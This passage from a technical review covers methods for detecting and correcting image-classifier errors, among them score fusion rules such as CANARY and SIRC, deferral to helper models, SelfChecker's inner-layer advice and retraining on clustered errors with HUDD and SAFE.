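S(B) = 0.70 × (−1.204) + 0.30 × (−0.511) = −1.00

so A becomes the more suspect image. Only 2% of correct predictions lie farther from their class than A does, and the logarithm makes such extreme values count heavily. With w at 0.95, the value for ViT-B/16, the scores are −1.07 for A and −1.17 for B, and the order from MSP stands.

The percentiles avoid the crowding that hurt Gogulapati's rule. MSPs of 0.99 and 0.9999 are almost equal, but if many correct predictions lie between them, their percentiles are far apart.

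CANARY also has far less to learn from errors. Its first three steps use only correctly classified images, and it uses labelled errors only to choose w. Shin and Kim choose the w that gives the highest AUROC on half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and check it on the other half, repeating this with five random splits. ViT-B/16 gets about 7,750 of the 50,000 wrong, so CANARY has thousands of errors for setting one number, while Gogulapati set three weights and a constant with 76.

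### Why most of the distance signal disappears

To find out which parts of a feature distance are useful, Shin and Kim varied which part of the features they used, how they measured distance, and whether they compared an image with its predicted class or with all classes.

When distance was the only signal, the choice of features made a difference of 2.1 points of AUROC and the type of distance 1.5. Comparing an image with its predicted class added the 5.6 points mentioned earlier, but only about 0.2 after fusion with MSP. An image close to its predicted class usually gets a confident prediction too, so MSP already contains most of the information this comparison provides.

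The small remainder still helped on difficult photographs. On ImageNet-A, which contains natural images that classifiers often misclassify, the class comparison improved on MSP for every network tested. Comparing with all classes helped less, and on ViT-B/16 it made the fused detector worse than MSP.

Shin and Kim conclude that a distance avoids this redundancy only if it ignores the main directions of variation. One of their own checks casts doubt on that. They varied the share of directions removed from 0 to 90%, and the fused AUROC changed by at most 0.0021. On the transformer Swin-B, where CANARY gained 0.0079 over MSP, the fused AUROC changed by less than 0.001 as the number of directions removed rose from 0 to 512. So CANARY works about as well on the full features. Shin and Kim explain that MSP already provides whatever the main directions contribute, but if so, step 1 mainly saves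 storage and isn't why the fusion works.

How the directions were found also made little difference, except that a sparse autoencoder did about two points worse. It did so despite leaving slightly less of the variation unexplained than a PCA with 256 directions (26.2% against 27.8%), so a more complete description of the features doesn't necessarily make a better error detector.

Another result suggests that part of the gain may simply come from knowing which classes are error-prone. Classes whose correctly classified images have widely scattered residuals also tend to have higher error rates, with rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.64 across networks. CANARY computes its percentiles over all classes together, so predictions of a scattered class will tend to look more unusual. Adding each predicted class's error rate to MSP would be an easy way to test this explanation.

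### Where CANARY helps

Shin and Kim tested five main networks on 77 sets of altered or unusual images. ImageNet-C supplies 75 of the sets by applying 15 corruptions at five strengths. The other two are ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, paintings and other renditions. The table gives the average AUROC over the 77 sets. The second column gives MSP's AUROC on ordinary ImageNet validation images.

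| Network | MSP, ordinary images | Weight on MSP | MSP, 77 sets | CANARY, 77 sets | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.0012 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.0079 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 |

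The gain is larger where MSP is weaker on ordinary images, so a user can roughly predict it before deployment. For example, of two versions of ViT-B/16 that differ only in their final training, the one with the better MSP gained 0.0008 and the other gained 0.0042. EfficientNet-B4's gain of 0.0088 means that CANARY correctly ranks about nine more of every thousand pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction. The largest gain in any group of images was also on EfficientNet-B4, where AUROC on ImageNet-R rose from 0.813 to 0.841.

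Shin and Kim found that CANARY matched or beat MSP on excess area under the risk-coverage curve in 382 of 385 combinations of network and image set. On AUROC, it did so in 379, and the largest loss was 0.0002. This is good evidence that the method is safe to add, but the evidence is narrower than the count suggests because most of the combinations use corrupted versions of the same photographs. The fused ranking also stays close to MSP's own because MSP has a weight of 0.95, which limits how much CANARY can gain or lose.

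Like the Mahalanobis distance, CANARY can't detect a confident error when the image's features are typical of the wrong class, because both percentiles will be high. Shin and Kim acknowledge this limit and leave deliberate attacks to future work.

CANARY's tests on smaller networks help reconcile the two studies. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the residual distance was almost useless by itself for a ResNet-18 and a larger convolutional network, with an AUROC of about 0.55 to 0.57. CANARY's rule mostly ignored this weak signal, putting a weight of 0.90 or 0.95 on MSP, and gained 0.0045 and 0.0011. Gogulapati's rule did not discount the distance in this way. Gogulapati's network was also a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, so there may have been little to gain there with any rule. However, Gogulapati's distance was a much better detector, at 0.822, though it used the full features and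 ordinary images.

Another difference is that Gogulapati used only ordinary images, while CANARY's reported gains are on altered and unusual ones, where confidence is less reliable. Running CANARY's rule on Gogulapati's saved scores would show how much of the disagreement comes from the rule alone.

### Fusion rules that need no labelled errors

Some fusion rules have no weights to learn from errors. SIRC, which Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, proposed, is designed for a stream of images that includes unknown classes. It multiplies the doubt in MSP by a factor that depends on a second score, s:

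suspicion = (1 − MSP) × (1 + exp(−b(s − a)))

The second score, s, might be the overall size of the features, or the negative of the size of their residual. A low s suggests an unfamiliar image. Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the average s on familiar images, and b to one divided by the standard deviation, so neither requires labelled errors.

For an image with an MSP of 0.90 and an average s, the factor is 1 + e⁻³ = 1.05, and the suspicion is 0.105, almost the same as 1 − MSP. If s is five standard deviations below average, the factor is 1 + e² = 8.39 and the suspicion is 0.84. The second score therefore has almost no effect on familiar images and a strong effect on very unusual ones.

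The multiplication also limits how well SIRC can catch confident mistakes. An image with an MSP of 0.999 starts with a suspicion of about 0.001. To score as suspect as an ordinary image with an MSP of 0.90, it would need an s more than seven standard deviations below average.

On a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, SIRC with the residual raised the average AUROC for separating correct predictions from unfamiliar images from 0.910 to 0.926. For images of pure noise, it rose from 0.893 to 0.982. For ordinary errors, AUROC fell by less than 0.002. Xia and Bouganis didn't expect a gain there, since the residual's size alone had an AUROC of 0.476, slightly worse than guessing.

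In Shin and Kim's comparison, SIRC with the residual had a slightly higher average AUROC than CANARY on ResNet-50 (0.8407 against 0.8401) but a lower one on the other four main networks. On ViT-B/16 it fell below MSP (0.8471 against 0.8537), and in its worst condition it lost 0.039. The comparison somewhat favours CANARY, which used thousands of labelled errors from each network to choose its weight. SIRC can't use errors to detect that its second score is unhelpful for a particular network.

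Simpler rules for combining scores can do much more harm. Xia and Bouganis point out that multiplying two scores gives a ranking that depends on where their scales start. Suppose one image has an MSP of 0.90 and a second score of 1.0, and another has 0.95 and 0.9. The products are 0.90 and 0.86, so the first image ranks as more trustworthy. Adding 10 to the second score of every image adds no information, but it changes the products to 9.9 and 10.4, so the other image now ranks higher.

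Shin and Kim tested a published rule that multiplies MSP by the share of familiar images with a larger reconstruction error, meaning a worse fit to the main directions of the features. This rule can rank a doubtful prediction as safer than a correct one. For example, a correct prediction with an MSP of 0.99 and a middling error scores 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, while a doubtful one with an MSP of 0.60 and a small error scores 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.54. Across four networks, the rule lowered AUROC by 5.6 to 10.6 points. When Shin and Kim combined the same reconstruction errors with MSP using CANARY's weighted rule, AUROC ranged from 2.7 points below that of MSP alone to 0.35 above. Because the signals were identical, most of the loss came from how they were combined, as may also have happened in Gogulapati's experiment.

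Li and colleagues keep the two scores separate instead of fusing them, and accept a prediction only if it passes both a familiarity threshold and a confidence threshold. With the best thresholds, two scores can't do worse than one, because either threshold can be loose enough to let everything through. But Li and colleagues report F1, which balances the share of accepted predictions that are correct against the share of correct predictions that are accepted, at the thresholds that work best on the test data. A real user has to choose the thresholds in advance. In the paper's experiments, the second score clearly helped when the foreign images were very different from the training classes, but helped only marginally when they were similar.

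### When the added signal brings new labels

Fusion has produced larger gains for classifiers built on CLIP, which labels an image by matching it to the names of the classes. Heng and Soh measure each image's distance to training images that the classifier got right and to those it got wrong. The difference between the two distances (on a logarithmic scale, averaged over the nearest neighbours) indicates which group the image resembles more. They add this difference to the margin, choosing a weight so that neither score dominates.

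The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve on ordinary ImageNet images, multiplied by 100, where lower is better. EVA is a network trained on ImageNet's labels.

| Score | CLIP | EVA |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 9.08 | 3.32 |
| Margin | 4.83 | 2.33 |
| Difference in distances | 4.60 | 2.60 |
| Margin and difference in distances | 3.98 | 2.31 |
| SIRC | 16.3 | 3.68 |

The fusion cuts the area for CLIP by more than half compared with MSP, but most of that improvement comes from replacing MSP with the margin, which uses the same outputs. (For CLIP, the row labelled MSP is a closely related score adapted to such models.) Adding the distances to the margin lowers the area by a further 18% for CLIP but only 1% for EVA. Heng and Soh's other version, which uses Mahalanobis distances, lowers it by 3% for EVA.

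The labels probably explain the difference between the two networks. CLIP makes its predictions without having trained on ImageNet's labelled images, so the distances add information about the classes that it lacked. EVA, by contrast, has already learned from those labels. The 1% to 3% result is more relevant to a conventional classifier, and it agrees with CANARY's small gains.

The same caution applies to TrustVLM, a detector described in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It averages the features of 16 labelled images of each class to make a prototype. Its score is MSP plus the similarity between the new image and the prototype of the predicted class, so it needs no fitted weight and no labelled errors. On 17 datasets, it improved AUROC by up to 9.14 points over earlier methods. However, the prototypes also raised accuracy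 by an average of 5.65 points when used for classification. The labelled images evidently held information about the classes that the original classifier lacked, which probably accounts for some of the gain in error detection.

### How many labels a fusion needs

Heng and Soh also tested the fused detector for CLIP with fewer labels. With 0.1% of ImageNet's labelled training images, about one per class, the area was 4.81, practically the same as for the margin alone. It fell to 4.58 with 1% of the images, 4.17 with 10%, and 3.98 with all of them.

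The version with Mahalanobis distances needs two averages for each class, one over the correct predictions and one over the wrong ones. With 10% of the labels its area was 4.19, but with 1% it rose to 10.5, more than twice the area for the margin alone. As in Gogulapati's experiment, estimating too many quantities from too few examples gave worse results than leaving out the extra signal.

Fitted weights can help when there are enough labels. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images, and combines scores that measure how much an answer depends on the image. Adding two of these scores with equal weights required no labelled errors. Learning the weights by logistic regression, the method that failed for Gogulapati, raised AUROC by a further 0.01 to 0.03 in most tests.

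A user could try several fusion rules and keep the best, but finding the best also takes labels. For example, two detectors for the same classifier might rank two images in opposite orders. If one of the two predictions is wrong, the better detector is the one that ranks it as more suspect, but identifying the wrong prediction takes a label. The classifier's accuracy doesn't affect this comparison, since both detectors score the same predictions.

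Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, calculated how many labels it takes to identify the best confidence score with certainty, whatever the remaining labels are. Kuboyama compared the scores using the measure that Traub and colleagues proposed as an alternative to the area under the risk-coverage curve. In ten tests with pretrained image classifiers, the procedure needed between 68% and 91% of 10,000 labels. Accepting any score within 0.0005 of the best reduced this to between 50% and 67%. A statistical test that tolerates some risk of a wrong choice would need fewer labels, but smaller gains from fusion take more labels to confirm.

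## From catching errors to correcting them

An error detector can flag a cat picture labelled "dog", but it doesn't supply the label "cat". To correct the mistake, a system can ask a helper, choose another label itself, or use its past errors to retrain the classifier. Some of these methods use information from inside the network, but they have no clear advantage in the published results.

### Passing suspect images to a helper

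Wu and colleagues suggest several helpers but didn't test any. In a car, a lidar sensor, which measures distances with laser pulses, could detect an obstacle when the classifier is unsure. Specialists could examine doubtful medical images or suspected malware. A small, fast network could pass its doubtful images to a larger one.

Write c for coverage, r for selective risk, and h for the helper's accuracy on the images it receives. Then

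overall accuracy = c × (1 − r) + (1 − c) × h

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right. With a lenient threshold, its detector sends 100 images to the helper, 60 of which the classifier got wrong. Coverage is 0.9, and 40 of the 900 accepted predictions are wrong, so selective risk is 4.4%. If the helper is right on 80% of the images it receives, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.956 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 94%. A strict threshold sends the helper 300 images, which include 90 of the 100 errors but also 210 correct predictions. The table gives the overall accuracy for both thresholds.

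| Helper's accuracy on the images it receives | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| 90% | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| 80% | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| 70% | 93.0% | 90.0% |
| 60% | 92.0% | 87.0% |

The strict threshold is better with a good helper and worse with a mediocre one, because the helper's answers replace the classifier's correct predictions as well as its errors. The classifier was right on 70% of the 300 images, so a helper with 70% accuracy leaves overall accuracy unchanged and a weaker one lowers it.

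The same reasoning applies to how strict the threshold should be. Moving from the lenient threshold to the strict one sends 200 more images to the helper, and the classifier had already labeled 170 of them correctly. The stricter threshold therefore improves accuracy only if the helper is right on more than 85% of those 200.

In Wu and colleagues' 100-class test, the classifier had correctly labelled 56% of the images that the balanced threshold discarded. Passing the discarded images to specialists would bring overall accuracy to 98.8% if the specialists were always right, but to only 94.3% if they were right 80% of the time. The strictest threshold discards nearly 2,000 more images, of which the classifier got 97% right, so using it would improve accuracy only if the specialists did better than 97% on those images, which few could.

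The benefit of a helper depends on its accuracy on the suspect images, which may be much lower than its average. A photograph that is too blurred for a small network may also be too blurred for a large one. In the invented example, suppose a larger network is right on 95% of all 1,000 images, but 30 of its 50 errors are among the 100 that the lenient threshold passes on. Its accuracy on those is only 70%, and the two networks together reach 93%, less than the larger one would reach alone. The arrangement could still be worthwhile because it saves computation. If the larger network takes ten times as much computation as the small one, using it on a tenth of the images takes only twice as much in total as running the small network alone.

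None of this requires looking inside the classifier. A white-box detector helps only if it is better than a black-box one at choosing which images to pass on.

### Vision-language models as a second opinion

A vision-language model, which relates images to text, can also act as the helper. It can often name the subject of a picture without training on the classifier's task. The model Kalita and Singh used recognised every mildly altered image, but those images weren't chosen for being hard to classify, so the result doesn't show how accurate the model would be on suspect images.

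The vision-language model's accuracy matters most on images where it disagrees with the classifier. Suppose the two disagree on 100 images, of which the classifier gets 55 right, the vision-language model gets 30 right and both get 15 wrong. Always adopting the vision-language model's label would reduce the number of correct predictions from 55 to 30. The disagreement would still be useful as a warning, since 45% of the classifier's labels in that group are wrong.

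The concept scores and TrustVLM's prototypes both made vision-language models more accurate by adding written descriptions or labelled images of the classes. A conventional classifier may gain less from this because it has already learned from many labelled images.

### Choosing another label from the outputs

Without a helper, the simplest correction is to switch to the class with the second-highest probability. Like any rule that always changes a flagged label, this turns every false alarm into an error. If the detector flags T wrong predictions and F correct ones, and the new label is right for a share a of the wrong ones, the number of correct predictions changes by

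a × T − F

With the lenient threshold above, T is 60 and F is 40, so the new label must be right for more than two thirds of the flagged errors to bring any gain.

Stability tests are another source of labels. Wang and colleagues end their paper on altering images by suggesting that the method could relabel images the network got wrong, but they don't describe or test a procedure. The obvious one is to take the label that the network gives most often to the altered copies. Their theory that misclassified images lie scattered among correctly classified ones gives some reason to expect this label to be right.

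Their measurements are less encouraging, because correcting an error takes much more instability than detecting it. If 40% of the copies change label, the image looks suspect, but the original label still wins the vote. Another label can win only if at least half the copies change.

On the handwritten digits, with the smallest alterations, an average of only 3.7% of the copies of misclassified images changed label. At most 7.4% of those images could have had at least half their copies change, since a larger share would push the average above 3.7%. A vote would therefore leave at least 92% of the errors uncorrected. With the largest alterations, the average was 14.5%, so a vote could change the label of at most 29% of the misclassified images. On CIFAR-10, the average was between 42% and 48%, so a vote could change many more labels, though not necessarily to the right ones.

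The same applies to votes among mutants of the network. In the experiments that introduced LCR, misclassified CIFAR-10 images had an average LCR of 32%, so at least a third of them would have kept their wrong label in such a vote.

Averaging the probabilities over altered views of an image is gentler because it changes the label only when another class has the highest average probability. But it can also lower accuracy, as the tests on medical images show.

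Output-based corrections can work well when the cause of the errors is known. Kalita and Singh's adjustment for class frequencies greatly improved the recognition of drusen scans using only the classifier's probabilities and each class's share of the data in training and in use.

### SelfChecker: advice from the inner layers

A network's inner layers may contain evidence for the right class that is missing from its output. In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021) cite an earlier finding that a network sometimes reaches the right answer at an inner layer and then changes it to a wrong one. To catch such cases, their system, SelfChecker, raises an alarm when the inner layers disagree with the output. It also proposes another label, which they call advice.

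SelfChecker estimates which internal values are typical for each class at each layer. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on the values of each training image in the class and adds the curves together. For a new image, SelfChecker counts one vote per layer, for the class whose combined curve is highest at the image's values in that layer.

Some layers are misleading, so SelfChecker uses labelled validation images to choose which ones to use. For each predicted class, it tries every combination of layers and keeps the one that best separates right from wrong predictions. A network with 20 layers has about a million combinations. SelfChecker then raises a provisional alarm if at least half of the chosen layers indicate a different class from the network's output.

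In one example, a network labels a handwritten 6 as "1". The votes from its three convolutional layers are 1, 6 and 6. Two of the three differ from the output, which triggers an alarm, and the advice is to change the label to "6".

The advice comes from a second vote, in which SelfChecker may use different layers for each candidate class. This vote gives more weight to classes that the network often confuses with the predicted one. If it returns the original label, SelfChecker cancels the alarm. If the first vote raised no alarm but the second returns a different label, SelfChecker raises one. For one network on Fashion-MNIST, the second vote cut false alarms from 323 to 91, while errors caught fell only from 402 to 376.

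Xiao and colleagues tested ten combinations of network and dataset. On average, SelfChecker raised an alarm on 60.6% of the wrong predictions and 2.0% of the correct ones. ConfidNet, which uses only the classifier's later features, caught 54.3% of the errors and had about twice the false alarm rate, but it took about 1 millisecond per image, compared with 35 for SelfChecker.

The comparison leaves out maximum softmax probability (MSP). Xiao and colleagues reject softmax confidence because 75% of one CIFAR-10 classifier's errors had an MSP above 0.70, but an overconfident classifier's MSP can still be good at ranking errors below correct predictions.

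The advice helped much less than the alarms. It raised accuracy by an average of 0.14 percentage points on 10-class datasets and lowered it by 0.65 points on CIFAR-100. Xiao and colleagues don't report how often the advice was right, but the formula above gives an estimate if we assume that every alarm replaced the original label. The table gives counts out of 10,000 test images, calculated from the rates they report.

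| Classifier | Errors flagged | Correct predictions flagged | Change in correct predictions | Estimated share of flagged errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 386 | 107 | +24 | 34% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 413 | 59 | +3 | 15% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 2,797 | 439 | −63 | 13% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 2,468 | 493 | −67 | 17% |

On CIFAR-10, picking one of the nine other classes at random would correct 11% of the flagged errors, so the advice for ResNet-20 was hardly better than random guessing. Switching to the class with the second-highest probability might have done better, but Xiao and colleagues compared the advice only with leaving the labels unchanged.

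They attribute the loss on CIFAR-100 to its having more classes and fewer validation images per class (100 instead of 1,000). The estimates fit that explanation for VGG-16, whose advice was right much less often with 100 classes. For ResNet-20, the advice was right about equally often on both datasets, but there were more false alarms for each error caught.

The inner layers were better at detecting errors than at identifying the right class. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, discarding the 472 flagged predictions would leave an error rate of 4.0% among the rest, compared with 7.9% for all predictions. Replacing the flagged labels with the ones the inner layers suggested leaves the overall error rate at 7.9%. Passing the flagged predictions to a helper that was right on 70% of them would lower the overall error rate to 5.2%.

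### Retraining on grouped errors

Relabelling fixes one prediction at a time, whereas retraining can remove a whole type of error if someone works out what the mistakes have in common. In a survey of diagnostic tools, Fraternali, Milani and colleagues (2022) describe two complementary ways to investigate this. One examines the network's internals to find which parts cause the errors, and the other treats the network as a black box and looks for properties of the images that make it fail.

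Between 2020 and 2023, a group based at the University of Luxembourg developed a black-box method and a white-box method and compared them, mostly on networks for monitoring drivers. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) introduced the white-box method, HUDD, which works in five steps.

1. For each misclassified test image, HUDD computes how relevant each internal unit was to the output. The technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output score backwards and divides it among the units of each layer. Like conductance, it is a form of attribution.
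2. HUDD groups images with similar patterns of relevance, using the layer that gives the most compact groups.
3. From a pool of new, unlabelled images, it selects those whose patterns are closest to the groups.
4. Engineers label the selected images, and HUDD duplicates some of them so that rare kinds of error count as much as common ones.
5. HUDD retrains the network on the original training images and the new ones together.

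Engineers can also inspect the groups to see what went wrong. HUDD sorted 5,371 errors from a network that judges gaze direction into 16 groups, so an engineer who looks at five images from each group views only 80. In some groups the pupil was barely visible, and in others the gaze was close to the boundary between two directions. Another group showed eyes looking straight ahead, a direction missing from the network's list of classes. Engineers have to add that class to correct the error, because more training images can't help while every available answer is wrong.

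*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) replaced the relevance patterns with features from a separate network already trained on ImageNet. Its method, SAFE, groups errors with similar features. SAFE never examines the failing network's internal values, but retraining still requires someone to change that network's weights. So a customer could group the errors and send the new images to the supplier for retraining.

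The table gives the percentage accuracy before and after retraining. For facial landmarks, an output counts as correct if the predicted points are on average within four pixels of the true ones. The two baselines used as many newly labelled images as HUDD but chose them at random. One retrained the network on all of these images, and the other only on those the network got wrong. The table gives the better of the two results.

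| Task | Before | Best baseline | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95 | 95.80 | 96.23 | 96.74 |
| Open or closed eyes | 88.03 | 92.33 | 94.41 | 96.29 |
| Head pose | 44.07 | 66.73 | 68.13 | 69.58 |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99 | 73.83 | 75.23 | 79.17 |
| Traffic signs | 81.65 | 92.73 | 93.03 | 93.47 |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12 | 96.67 | 97.04 | 97.14 |

Most of the improvement came from adding new labelled images, regardless of how the engineers chose them. In the last four tasks, the best baseline achieved at least 94% of HUDD's gain. For head pose and facial landmarks, the new images added two simulated faces to a training set that had only six, so almost any selection would have helped.

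Even HUDD's small lead over the baselines may be overstated. HUDD and SAFE both choose new images that resemble errors in the test set, and the researchers measured accuracy on that same test set. The baselines did not use those errors to choose images. A fairer test would group the errors from one set of images and measure accuracy on another.

SAFE and HUDD shared that advantage, so it doesn't explain why SAFE did better on all six networks. SAFE's lead ranged from 0.10 to 3.94 points and was statistically significant on every task except eyeglasses. The largest lead, on facial landmarks, may partly reflect more data, because SAFE selected 659 images to label and HUDD selected 502. On four of the other five tasks, SAFE did better with fewer labelled images.

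These results still don't isolate the effect of access, because SAFE also changed how the method groups errors and selects new images. Attaoui and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the selection rule. They say HUDD compares new images with the centre of each group, which works poorly for irregularly shaped groups, whereas SAFE uses many representative points. But this explanation is doubtful, because Fahmy and colleagues describe HUDD as using the closest error in each group, not the centre.

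SAFE's practical advantages are clearer. In the slowest case, extracting its features took three and a half minutes, while HUDD needed 65 minutes to compute its relevance patterns. SAFE's features never took up more than 75 megabytes, while HUDD's patterns took up between 3.6 and 79 gigabytes. SAFE's groups of images were also easy to interpret without any information from inside the faulty network. When 19 doctoral students looked at five images from a group, 89% of their answers identified what the images had in common.

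### Which features group errors best

A later study by the same researchers, *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023), varied the parts of the method separately, comparing 99 combinations of features, grouping methods and ways of compressing the features. The researchers caused errors on purpose so that they knew the true cause of each one, for example by blurring images, adding noise or covering a person's mouth with a hand. They then measured purity, the share of a group's images that have the same cause. If nine of ten images in a group are blurred and the other is dark, the group's purity is 90%.

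Features from a separate ImageNet network gave a median purity of 80%, compared with 65% for the alternatives. These included HUDD's relevance patterns and features from autoencoders, which are networks trained to compress and reconstruct images. The best combination used a separate ResNet-50 and reached 94.9%. Adapting the separate network to the task made the groups less pure, apparently because the network lost general visual features that had helped to identify the causes.

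The researchers also explain why relevance patterns did worse. Blur affects the whole picture, but the patterns mainly record which parts influenced the output. If one blurred face has a shadow over the mouth and another has one over the eyes, the network may respond to them differently, so HUDD may group them separately even though blur caused both errors.

This is better evidence for black-box grouping than the earlier accuracy figures, since it compares the features across many grouping methods. But the test may favour features that describe what an image looks like, because the researchers created the failures by making visible changes. Relevance patterns might do better on errors with no obvious visual cause, such as those made by a network that relies on the background. The researchers also didn't retrain any networks, so the study doesn't show how much accuracy improves when the groups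 are purer.
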